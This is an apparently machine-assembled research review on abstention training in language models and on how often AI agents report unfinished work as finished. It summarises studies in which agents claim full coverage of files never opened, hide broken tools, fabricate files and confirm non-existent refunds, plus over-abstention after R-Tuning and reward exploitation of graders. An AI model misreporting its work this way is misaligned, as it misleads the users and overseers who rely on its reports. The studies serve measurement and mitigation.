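| Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7% | 40.0% | 38.5% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.5% | 14.9% | 16.4% | 38% |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.0% | 21.8% | 18.5% | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.9% | 20.8% | 17.9% | 19% |

The percentages of wrong answers count only the questions the model attempted. Asaria and colleagues detected no difference between the two kinds of training on any of the six models. With 700 test questions and so few answers, they could have missed a modest difference, but the answer key clearly didn't give a large advantage.

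The low answer rates are a serious drawback. After training without the key, Llama-3.1-8B answered 38% of the questions and got about 84% of those right, or about 32% of all the questions. Before training, it got 55.5% of its answers right. If it attempted nearly every question then, the training removed over 40% of its correct answers along with most of its wrong ones.

The method also can't catch the model's high-confidence errors, because it trains the model to repeat them. Asaria and colleagues report that such errors made up 36% of all questions. That figure presumably reflects a less cautious setting than those in the table. It can't come from the table's settings, because the models there attempted at most 38% of the questions and got most of them right.

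### A reward for three outcomes

Supervised examples fix in advance which questions the model should answer with "I don't know", even though the model may change during training. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, instead used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. This is the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, with the confidence target set at 50%. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, an answer earns $2p - 1$ on average, so the model should answer when $p$ is above one half. If abstaining earns $a$ instead of 0, the threshold becomes $(1+a)/2$.

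Wei and colleagues trained with GRPO, which reinforces responses that score above the average for a group of responses to the same question. If six of eight responses are wrong and two abstain, a two-way reward of 1 for correct answers and −1 for everything else gives all eight −1, and the model learns nothing from them. The three-way reward gives abstentions 0, which raises the average to −0.75. Each abstention then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58, so the model learns to abstain on such questions.

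Abstention scores above the average for the group of responses when more of them are wrong than correct, and below it when more are correct. The reward can therefore discourage abstention on questions the model usually gets right, without anyone labelling those questions beforehand.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and gave it retrieved documents that might contain the answers. The results below are shares of all CRAG test questions.

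| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Supervised, always with an answer | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0.0% |
| Supervised, with "I don't know" (R-Tuning) | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, two-way reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The last two rows are the most informative because only the reward differs. The two-way reward almost eliminated abstention. The three-way reward halved the wrong answers and lowered accuracy by 3.7 points, so most of the extra abstentions replaced errors. Accuracy dropped more on average across CRAG and three question sets that the model hadn't trained on, with correct answers falling from 52.2% to 44.4% and wrong ones from 47.7% to 18.8%.

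In this experiment, the model also abstained more often when the reward for abstaining was higher, as the formula predicts. With rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, it abstained on 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of the CRAG questions. This is direct evidence that the training objective can set how often a model abstains.

### Reasoning training reduces abstention

Few reasoning models are trained with such a reward. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested how well 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 recognised questions with no definite answer. Their benchmark combines 20 datasets containing over 35,000 such questions. Some rest on false premises or concern things nobody knows, and others leave out necessary details. For example, one asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. The main measure is the share of these questions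 on which a model abstains. Expressing uncertainty or asking for the missing detail counts as abstaining.

To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary assistants they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They did worse even on mathematics and science questions, the subjects they had trained on, and often invented information missing from the questions. Letting them reason for longer improved their accuracy on answerable questions, but they abstained just as often as before or less.

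DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B learned to reason by imitating examples written by stronger models, so their results don't directly show the effect of a reward. Tülu 3 provides a better test because its developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. Supervised examples and preference tuning mostly increased abstention, except on questions with missing details. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers then reduced abstention.

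Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, used reinforcement learning to train four open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. They instructed the models to reply "I don't know" when they didn't know the answer, but all the problems had answers, so that reply never earned a reward. On UMWP, a set of unanswerable word problems written by people, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct replied "I don't know" 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models showed similar drops.

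They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, which OpenAI's o3-mini produced, for example by deleting a necessary number. On these problems, only "I don't know" earned the reward. The table compares training with and without them.

| Model | "I don't know" on unanswerable maths (UMWP) | "I don't know" on unanswerable factual questions (SelfAware) | Accuracy on school maths (GSM8K) |
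|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |

The smallest model barely changed, but when 30% of its training problems were unanswerable, it abstained about 90% of the time with little loss of accuracy. The proportion that works evidently varies between models. On AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, the 10% mixture lowered the four models' accuracy by between 3 and 10 points.

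Shi and colleagues take the SelfAware results as a sign that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. The test can't establish that, because it contained only unanswerable factual questions, and every answerable question in the study was mathematical. A model that said "I don't know" to all factual questions would have scored 100%. The training data may also have encouraged some needless abstention, since about 13% of o3-mini's versions of the questions weren't properly unanswerable in a sample the researchers checked by hand.

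*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) finds a similar pattern in newer models. It compares reasoning models with their instruction-tuned counterparts on questions with and without the necessary information. The reasoning models tended to do worse at abstaining than at answering, while their counterparts did better at abstaining. This difference came mainly from four of the six pairs. Part of it could be because the reasoning models were better at answering, so it doesn't by itself show that they got worse at abstaining. The reasoning models also reasoned for at least as long about the unanswerable questions as about the answerable ones, and rewarding efficient reasoning improved their abstention.

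Reasoning doesn't have to suppress abstention. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, the same algorithm reduced abstention when "I don't know" could never earn a reward and increased it when that answer could.

### How a model chooses between answering and abstaining

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) argues that reasoning models answer unanswerable questions despite registering the problem internally, rather than because they fail to detect it. Their internal states reflect whether a question is solvable even when their replies don't.

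Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of a model that settle the matter. Just before the model writes its first token, they take its score for the likeliest token that would begin an answer and subtract its score for the likeliest token that would begin an abstention:

$$\Delta = z_{\text{answer}} - z_{\text{abstain}} .$$

A positive $\Delta$ means the model is leaning towards answering. The sign of $\Delta$ matched what the model went on to do 97.6% of the time in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

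In a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the answerable one had the higher $\Delta$ about 81% of the time. But $\Delta$ was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions. In those cases the model carried some sign that the question was unanswerable, but the sign was too weak to stop it from answering.

Because $\Delta$ is approximately a sum of contributions from the model's components, Nguyen and colleagues could look for the important ones. They attached an adjustable gate to each component and trained the gates to raise $\Delta$ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They also pushed all the gates towards open in one run and towards closed in another, and counted a component as important if its gate resisted. Typically about 5% of the components met this test. Those favouring an answer tended to act in earlier layers, while those favouring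 abstention acted later and were often too weak to reverse the decision.

A small classifier that read the activity of these components was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the model itself at deciding whether to answer, and made fewer than half as many needless abstentions. The classifier learned from labelled questions, which may explain some of its advantage. All the models had already been through post-training, so the study can't show which stage of training made the push towards answering so strong. The results do suggest that teaching a model to abstain can partly mean getting it to act on a signal it already has.

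### Abstention and refusal are separate but connected

Safety training teaches models to decline harmful requests, and these refusals can look much like an honest "I can't answer that." If a single internal tendency to decline produced both, training one would also change the other. To test whether it does, Lim and colleagues altered the internal activity of three open models during text generation.

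The researchers first compared each model's average activity on unanswerable and answerable questions. They treated the difference as a direction and found one shared across three datasets, which covered missing evidence, unsolvable mathematics and false premises. Pushing the activity along this direction made the models abstain on 88% to 93% of trivia questions they had previously answered. The researchers found a separate direction for safety refusal by comparing harmful and harmless requests.

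The directions for abstention and refusal overlapped only partly and produced different replies, so abstention is at least partly distinct from safety refusal. For example, one question asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony. Llama 3.1 replied that there was no record of any such person when pushed towards abstention, but said it couldn't provide information on that when pushed towards refusal.

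Still, the behaviours weren't independent. Pushing against the abstention direction made all three models much less likely to refuse harmful requests, even though the direction came entirely from harmless questions. Removing the overlap between the directions weakened this effect in two models but didn't eliminate it. The intervention requires access to a model's internals and isn't the same as training, but developers who train a model to abstain less still have good reason to check whether its safety refusals have changed too.

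The Caesar example also shows a weakness in how researchers count abstentions. The answer is Cleopatra, so "there is no record" is a confident falsehood, but it can count as an abstention because it rejects the question's premise. Lim and colleagues say they measured whether the models changed their behaviour, not whether the abstentions were justified.

### Declining too often

A model can learn to abstain so broadly that it is of little use outside its training subject. Wei and colleagues tested their CRAG-trained models, without further training, on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Before the CRAG training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 83.0% right. After R-Tuning, it abstained on 91.3% and got only 2.4% right. The model trained with the three-way reward abstained on 2.7% and got 84.6% right. R-Tuning had apparently taught the model to say "I don't know" largely regardless of whether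 it could solve the problem.

Commercial models also differ widely. In *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked 25 models, mostly from 2025, for short overviews of randomly chosen people, places, works and other subjects. Each overview had to include three specific facts. An automatic filter sorted the replies into abstentions, replies that broadly matched the subject and replies that didn't. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

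| Model | Abstained | Matched the subject | Didn't match the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.4% | 78% | 22% |
| GPT-5-mini | 49.7% | 46% | 4% |
| GPT-5 | 10.1% | 83% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.4% | 44% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.0% | 84% | 14% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 55.9% | 22% | 22% |

The benchmark doesn't measure whether a model knew the answers it declined to give. Of OpenAI's two small models, GPT-5-mini's share of mismatched replies was 18 percentage points lower than GPT-4.1-mini's, but its share of matching replies was also 32 points lower. If the two models know roughly the same things, GPT-5-mini held back more good replies than bad ones. This is only a guess, because they are different models and may not know the same things.

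A model that abstains often doesn't necessarily abstain on the right questions. gpt-oss-20b abstained the most, but half of the replies it gave were about something else. Llama-3.1-8B, however, abstained more than Gemma-2-9B, and its extra abstentions seem to have replaced mostly bad answers. Both models matched the subject 38.8% of the time, but Llama abstained on 31.2% of the questions and gave mismatched replies to 30.0%, while Gemma abstained on 2.5% and gave mismatched replies to 58.7%.

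### Train for accuracy, then choose which answers to give

An operator can reduce errors without training a model to abstain, by using a separate program to estimate how likely each answer is to be correct and withhold those below a threshold. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked what abstention training adds to this. For a fair comparison, they set the threshold so that both approaches answered the same share of questions.

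At a fixed answer rate $c$, a method can reduce errors by giving better answers or by being better at choosing which ones to withhold. The researchers separate the two exactly:

$$r = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}} .$$

Here $r$ is the error rate among the answers given, and $r_0$ is the error rate of the original model when it answers everything. $G_{\text{ans}}$ is the net number of answers that training corrected, divided by the number of answers given. $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong.

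Suppose the original model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. A method withholds 30 answers, 24 of which would have been wrong, leaving 16 errors among 70 answers, or 23%. If training also corrects seven of the remaining errors, nine are left, or 13%. Someone who saw only the drop from 40% to 13% might credit all of it to better abstention.

When the researchers applied this analysis to TruthRL, which uses a three-way reward, they found that it chose when to abstain about as well as a method that requires no training. On average, 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined to answer were ones the original model got wrong. The training-free method, which estimates confidence from how much the meaning of repeated answers varies, achieved 84.6%. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers.

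They therefore propose training the model only for accuracy and adding a confidence estimator afterwards, a method they call TAPS. Their best estimator overall was a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled answers that uses the model's internal activity as input. The table shows error rates among the answers given, averaged over three models and three sets of factual questions. Each row uses the answer rates of the abstention method listed in it. UCPO, another reinforcement learning method, adjusts the reward for abstaining during training.

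| Abstention method | Its error rate | Original model with probe | TAPS with probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

TAPS clearly beat R-Tuning and UCPO, which both did worse than the original model with a probe. Its advantage over TruthRL is much less certain. TAPS's error rate was 1.5 points lower on average than those of three versions of TruthRL with different abstention rewards, but that advantage came entirely from Qwen3-8B, where its error rate was about 5 points lower. On the other two models, its error rate was 0.3 points higher on average.

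The stronger argument for TAPS is that an operator can change the threshold at any time, while a model trained to abstain has one built-in answer rate. Zhang, Wang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and in eight of nine settings the answer rate varied by less than 5 percentage points. In the ninth, Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer questions when abstaining earned less, the reverse of what the reward should encourage. Wei and colleagues had found a clear effect in the expected direction, but they trained on other questions and supplied documents. It remains unclear how reliably the reward sets the level of caution. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) tries to build the control into the model by stating the reward for abstaining in the prompt, with values from 0.2 to 0.8 during training.

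In the TAPS tests, training for accuracy often weakened the model's own confidence signals, especially in Llama-3.1-8B, but a probe fitted after the training could still tell right answers from wrong ones about as well as before. The overconfident models still contained information about which answers were right, even where they no longer expressed it. Users benefit only if the operator adds an estimator that uses this information, and the tests covered only short factual answers. When one sentence in a long report is doubtful, withholding the whole reply is a poor solution.

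### Hedges that inform and hedges that don't

A model can hedge a doubtful answer instead of withholding it, but the hedge is useful only if hedged answers are wrong more often than plain ones. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, gets 60 right, and hedges 50. If 30 of the hedged answers and 30 of the plain ones are right, readers can't use the hedges to decide which answers to check. They can if only 15 of the hedged answers are right, compared with 45 of the plain ones. The model hedges equally often in both cases, so counting words like "probably" doesn't show whether its hedges are useful.

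A model's hedging can also fail to match its own uncertainty. Asaria and colleagues cite *MetaFaith*, a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, as a caution that good calibration and faithful expression of uncertainty can diverge. If a model gives the same wrong date in ten attempts out of ten, stating that date plainly is faithful to the model's internal state. If it gives three different dates across ten attempts, stating one of them plainly is unfaithful, even if that one is right.

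The training recipes aim for different targets. R-Tuning with an answer key attaches "I am unsure" to questions the model got wrong, however consistently it gave the wrong answer. The entropy-based version attaches it to questions on which the model's answers vary, which is closer to faithfulness. For short factual questions the two targets may often coincide, since Asaria and colleagues found no difference between training with and without a key. They differ when the model is confidently wrong, because those errors can be identified only with an answer key.

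Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models expressed more doubt about unanswerable questions in their written reasoning than in their final replies, which were often definite. The written reasoning is imperfect evidence of a model's uncertainty because it may not reflect what drives the answer. But a system prompt describing when to abstain increased abstention in both reasoning and ordinary models, which suggests that models can show some of the missing caution without retraining.

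### What developers' written rules ask for

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, a document describing how the company wants its models to behave, ranked five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Scoring answers only as right or wrong doesn't capture most of these distinctions.

How cautious a model should be depends on how far apart the outcomes are scored, not just on their order. Suppose, for illustration, that a plain correct answer earns 1 point, a hedged correct answer 0.8, an abstention 0, a hedged wrong answer −0.5 and a plain wrong answer −1. A model would then do best to abstain when its chance of being right is below about 38%, hedge between 38% and 71%, and answer plainly above that. If a hedged wrong answer lost 0.8 points instead of 0.5, the model should abstain below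 50%, answer plainly above it, and never hedge.

In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and transparent about its confidence. Claude should also say so when it declines to do something, and it shouldn't deliver a deliberately weaker result while pretending otherwise.

These documents are evidence of what the companies want, but a model's behaviour has to be measured separately. The Model Spec contained the same ranking when OpenAI released GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini in 2025, but one abstained on almost none of the KGHaluBench questions and the other on half.

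## How often do AI agents report unfinished work as finished?

OverclaimBench, the test suite that Smyth and colleagues published in September 2026, is the most direct measurement of how often agents overstate their work. Agents left files unopened in about two thirds of its reviews, and about four fifths of the reports on those incomplete reviews were misleading. Other studies give very different figures, partly because they count different things.

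### Five file reviews with planted defects

Each scenario gives an agent a folder of files and asks for a one-page brief, including an account of what the review covered.

| Scenario | Task | Files | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit | Find the main risks in a billing service | 100 | 4 |
| Infrastructure review | Assess the security of a company's infrastructure from its configuration files | 100 | 1 |
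| Release check | Decide whether a payments service is ready to ship | 221 | 4 |
| Proof review | Check a collection of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 |
| Sprint planning | Turn a software team's backlog into a plan for its next round of work | 519 | 3 |

All five tasks can be completed, with working tools and no missing files. The largest scenario fills 76% of the smallest context window among the eight commercial models tested, so those agents had room to read everything. Smyth and colleagues can't rule out that context limits affected the four open models.

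To work out which files an agent opened, the researchers list every line that appears in only one file of the scenario. A file counts as opened if at least one of its unique lines appears in the output of a tool the agent used, such as a file reader or a search. The file's name alone isn't enough. The rule is lenient because a single line is enough for a long file to count as opened.

The planted defects show whether the unread files mattered. In the infrastructure review, for example, the defect is a disabled automatic response to a fraud alarm. Before the tests, the researchers recorded every line needed to identify each defect. They also confirmed that a model given only the relevant files reported the defect, and that it no longer did so when they removed the defect.

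Every run gets one of four verdicts. If the agent opened every file, a program assigns "all files touched". Otherwise, Claude Opus 4.8 reads the agent's final message and saved report, along with a list of the files it did and didn't open, and chooses between admission, omission and overclaim. Three runs illustrate the difference:

- **Admission:** Claude Opus 5 opened 87 of the 240 proof files. It said that it had read 74 of them line by line, and named the largest group of unread proofs as the main gap.
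- **Omission:** GPT-5.6-terra opened 136 of the 221 files in the release check. It reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, but never mentioned that it had left 85 unread.
- **Overclaim:** Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proof files and said that it had read all 240 in full.

### Most incomplete reviews were presented as complete

Smyth and colleagues ran each of twelve models 20 times per scenario. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code scenarios, which left 1,140 runs. In 774 of them (67.9%), the agent left at least one file unopened. It explicitly claimed full coverage in 52.8% of those runs, didn't mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in 19.6%.

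The table counts overclaims and omissions together as misleading. The last column is calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Runs with unopened files | Overclaimed, of those runs | Misleading, of those runs | Misleading, of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59% | 59% | 36% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 52% | 65% | 39% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 of 100 | 58% | 67% | 40% |
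| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 74% | 75% | 40% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 10% | 76% | 62% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 74% | 82% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 64% | 83% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 55% | 85% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 of 100 | 63% | 85% | 57% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 of 100 | 34% | 90% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 58% | 95% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 56% | 96% | 75% |

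The ranking depends heavily on which column is used. Grok-4.6 looks by far the most honest if only explicit false claims count, but it usually didn't mention the gap. GPT-5.6-sol left files unopened in fewer runs than DeepSeek-V4-Flash but misled more often in those runs, so the two produced almost the same number of misleading reports.

Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it, so the overclaims weren't mostly cases of an agent overlooking a few files. The lenient rule also misses some shallow reading. In 17.8% of the runs that opened every file, the agent read less than half of the lines, and the rule doesn't count an overclaim in those runs even if the agent claims to have read everything in full.

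The judge assessed each of the 774 incomplete runs eight times and gave the same verdict every time for 91.1% of them. Most disagreements were about whether a run was an overclaim or an omission. This consistency doesn't establish that the verdicts were correct, and Anthropic developed both the judge and three of the tested models.

### What the unread files contained

Agents that overclaimed missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 42.0% for agents that did not disclose a gap and 32.4% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, 76.8%, but their readers knew the review was incomplete.

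These figures combine scenarios of different difficulty. Admissions were more common in the proof review, where the defects were also harder to spot, which helps explain the 76.8%. The mix of scenarios may also explain part of the gap between 58.2% and 32.4%. Still, reading the evidence clearly mattered, since agents reported 83.2% of the defects for which they had read all of it and only 1.8% of the others. An agent that overclaims tells the user that no further check is needed, although the overclaim doesn't cause the agent to miss the defect.

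### Requiring or forbidding delegation

Many agents can delegate parts of a job to subagents, and OverclaimBench counts files that subagents open. In the main test, agents could choose whether to delegate. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 61 of its 100 runs, while Claude Opus 5 never did. Smyth and colleagues therefore ran a separate experiment with three Claude and three GPT models. They required delegation in 600 runs and forbade it in another 600, with otherwise identical tasks.

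| Result | Delegation forbidden | Delegation required |
|---|---|---|
| Files opened, on average | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Runs with unopened files | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading, of those runs | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading, of all runs | 46.0% | 30.5% |

The researchers conclude that delegation improves coverage but not honesty. That is fair for the reviews that remained incomplete, but delegation also cut the total number of misleading reports by about a third (last row, calculated from their results), because agents finished more of the reviews.

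Admissions fell even faster, from 66 to 12. Perhaps agents that would have read only some of the files and admitted it instead delegated the rest to subagents and finished the job. A main agent may also pass on a subagent's false claim to have read everything. Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 can relay subagents' claims without verifying them.

### How far the results generalise

OverclaimBench has only five scenarios, all deliberately demanding. It uses large folders with the evidence scattered across files, partly because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. The 67.9% and 80.4% figures therefore describe long, tedious reviews rather than agents' work in general.

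The designers also refined the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or Anthropic's models generally. Opus 5 still had the lowest rate of misleading reports. Comparisons between developers need more caution because each commercial model ran in its own developer's software.

### Work reports in real coding sessions

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied ordinary software work instead of designed tests. They randomly sampled 500 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between developers and coding agents in public projects. The sample yielded 435 usable work reports, and they compared the claims in each with the agent's earlier actions. In 162 reports (37.24%), they found at least one claim that the record contradicted or didn't support.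 Of these, 62 had one such claim, 43 had two and 57 had three or more.

The researchers sorted 339 false claims into four categories, which could overlap. The claims came from a separate set of cases in which a user had challenged a report and the agent had then admitted or corrected the error.

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | The agent says a plugin will start normally after testing it only with a mock client |
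| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reports 14 open to-do items when there are ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent presents a possible cause of silent audio as established |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent credits a new fix to a pull request that had merged before the fix existed |

Overstated completeness was the largest subtype of overstated success, with 110 claims, or 32.4% of the total. In one case, an agent updated a form, ran a successful build and reported, "All changes are in place", although other controls on the same page still needed the change.

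This classification covers more than OverclaimBench does. An agent that claims to have read a file it never opened misstates its own actions, but one that wrongly says a repair works may simply have misjudged the code.

Correcting these reports took a median of three more user messages (average 4.3) and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time (average 12.7). Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages about these problems, compared with 18% of randomly chosen messages from other sessions. Some of that dissatisfaction was probably about the broken software rather than the false report.

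Yang and colleagues drew the disputed claims from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, an earlier study by Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026). That study examined 20,574 sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly objected to something the agent did. Inaccurate self-reporting occurred in 22.58% of these episodes, and its share grew over time. But the overall rate of episodes fell, so the growing share doesn't by itself mean that false reports became more frequent. Across the two studies, only Yang and colleagues' random sample can include false reports that developers never noticed.

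### Search agents that stop too early

An agent can also leave work unfinished by checking only some of the conditions an answer must meet. Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Enough Not Enough?*, collected 215 questions whose answers had to satisfy at least three independent conditions. Another model tracked whether the search results supported each condition and whether the agent treated it as satisfied. The researchers call an answer underverified if the agent commits to it while at least one condition is unsupported or contradicted.

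They describe four patterns, which can overlap:

- **Bare assertion:** the agent says a condition holds without evidence.
- **Overlooked refutation:** the agent finds contrary evidence but doesn't reject the answer.
- **Stagnation:** the agent repeats searches that add nothing, then answers anyway.
- **Premature exit:** the agent stops without ever addressing one of the conditions.

Depending on the agent, 52% to 95% of questions ended with an underverified answer. Tongyi DeepResearch had the lowest rate and was also the most accurate, with 56.7% of its answers correct. Some underverified answers were correct, so grading only the final answers would not have revealed the skipped checks.

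The measure doesn't require the agent to say that it checked everything. It also counts a condition as unsupported if the agent already knew the fact but found no evidence for it in its search. The results are therefore better evidence of incomplete checking than of false reporting.

*CAVEAT* (2026) found a similar pattern in shopping agents, which often said they had searched enough after comparing only a few products. On the paper's hardest tasks, GPT-5.6-Sol failed 50 times, each time stopping on page 1 of 88 and buying an acceptable but inferior product.

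### Failed tasks reported as successes

Some agents fail even after doing everything they planned, so it matters whether they report the failure. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations from tau2-bench, where a program checks whether the agent made the right changes to a database. In 616 of the 1,730 failures (35.6%), the agent ended by claiming success, for example by confirming a refund that didn't exist.

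The rate was 45% in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani also found false success in 75.8% of 1,879 failed runs from AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps. Those runs came from older models and excluded cases in which the agent never reported a result.

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 200 tasks made impossible by broken tools, irrelevant documents or files that didn't exist. When the file reader was broken, the models failed to report this in 62.5% of runs on average, ranging from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi-K2. When asked to download and analyse a file that didn't exist, they concealed the problem in 60.7% of runs and fabricated the file in 45.0%. GPT-5 never did either in that test, but it failed to report a missing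 download tool in 72.5% of runs.

For three models, removing answer-format requirements, such as choosing from a list of options, lowered the rate of unreported failures from about 90% to between 47.5% and 72.5%. A multiple-choice format leaves little room to say that the file wouldn't open, so some of these failures may reflect the instructions as much as a tendency to conceal problems.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports much lower rates. Agents asserted a missing value, or invented a reason for not giving one, in 10–25% of cases, depending on the prompt. Nearly all of this happened when the tool's output didn't signal the failure, and agents that were told of a failure reported it honestly. The broken tools in Guo and colleagues' tests did return error messages, so the two results are hard to reconcile. Differences in models, tasks and answer formats could all contribute to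 the discrepancy.

*AgentDecept* (2026) compares tasks with and without pressures such as orders from an authority. It found both unsupported claims of completion and reports that selectively left out known limitations.

### What users report

Users' accounts show which failures bother them, but not how often those failures happen. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and found 4,367 that described at least one failure in delegated work. They sorted the 6,623 failures in these posts into 23 categories. Misrepresented work, such as saying that a file had been updated when it hadn't, made up 10.3% of the failures, and stopping before the task was done made up 4.5%.

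The researchers warn against treating these shares as estimates of how common the failures are, since people tend to post about unusual or frustrating experiences. They showed descriptions of the failures to 73 experienced users and asked which they had encountered. The most common categories on Reddit weren't the ones these users had encountered most often. The users rated stopping early as relatively minor, but considered misrepresented work both serious and hard to notice.

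### Why these percentages can't be ranked

Each percentage is a share of something different.

| Source | Result | Share of what? |
|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | 80.4% misleading | Reviews with unopened files |
| Yang and colleagues | 37.24% with an unfaithful claim | Sampled work reports, whether or not the work was finished |
| Yang and colleagues | 32.4% overstated completeness | False claims that users challenged and agents admitted |
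| Tang and colleagues | 22.58% inaccurate self-reporting | Episodes in which developers objected |
| Ko and colleagues | 52–95% underverified | All questions given to a search agent |
| Advani | 35.6% false success | Failed customer-service tasks |
| Guo and colleagues | 62.5% unreported | Tasks with a broken file reader |
| Mittal and colleagues | 10.3% misrepresented work | Failures described on Reddit |

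The rate of false success depends heavily on the denominator. The 616 false successes in Advani's study are 35.6% of the failures but only 6.2% of all the conversations. The two percentages from Yang and colleagues come from different samples, and users may be more likely to notice some kinds of false claim than others, so multiplying the percentages would not give a valid estimate of how many reports overstate completeness.

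Someone who reads "the review is complete" needs to know how often such claims are false. *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long patient-advocacy cases, found that of 717 final summaries that clearly claimed completion, 233 (32%) came from runs that hadn't reached every required outcome.

At least about 53% of agents' claims of full coverage in OverclaimBench were false. Agents falsely claimed full coverage in 409 runs and opened every file in only 366, so at most 366 such claims could be true. This figure still isn't comparable with the 32% from BABA-Bench, because an agent has to achieve the required outcomes there but only has to see one line of every file in OverclaimBench.

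## Does training cause agents to overstate what they finished, and what reduces it?

Reinforcement learning probably makes agents more likely to misreport their work, although the closest experiment measured broken promises and falsified records, not false claims of completion. Training can also reduce misreporting. OpenAI rewarded GPT-5 for admitting that it couldn't do impossible tasks, and the model misreported its work far less often than its predecessor, though it still did so on about a sixth of the coding tasks designed to provoke misreporting.

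### Four possible causes

The simplest way training can cause overclaiming is through graders who can't tell a good report from good work. If the grader sees only the report, as in the earlier example of the 40-file review, a false claim of full coverage gets the same reward as a true one. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) explains that rewarding true answers makes honesty the best policy in general, but an agent that learns what causes the grader's mistakes may gain by exploiting them. Those mistakes are very predictable when the grader never looks at the log.

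Training could also cause agents to overstate what they finished even if graders never made a mistake. Suppose every review in training was short enough that agents always finished it. "Finish the review" and "write a report that says the review is finished" would then earn the same reward, so training would not favour the first aim over the second. The difference would appear only later, on a review of 500 files. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions a well-known case from a video game, in which an agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right instead, because the coin had always been at the right-hand end of the level.

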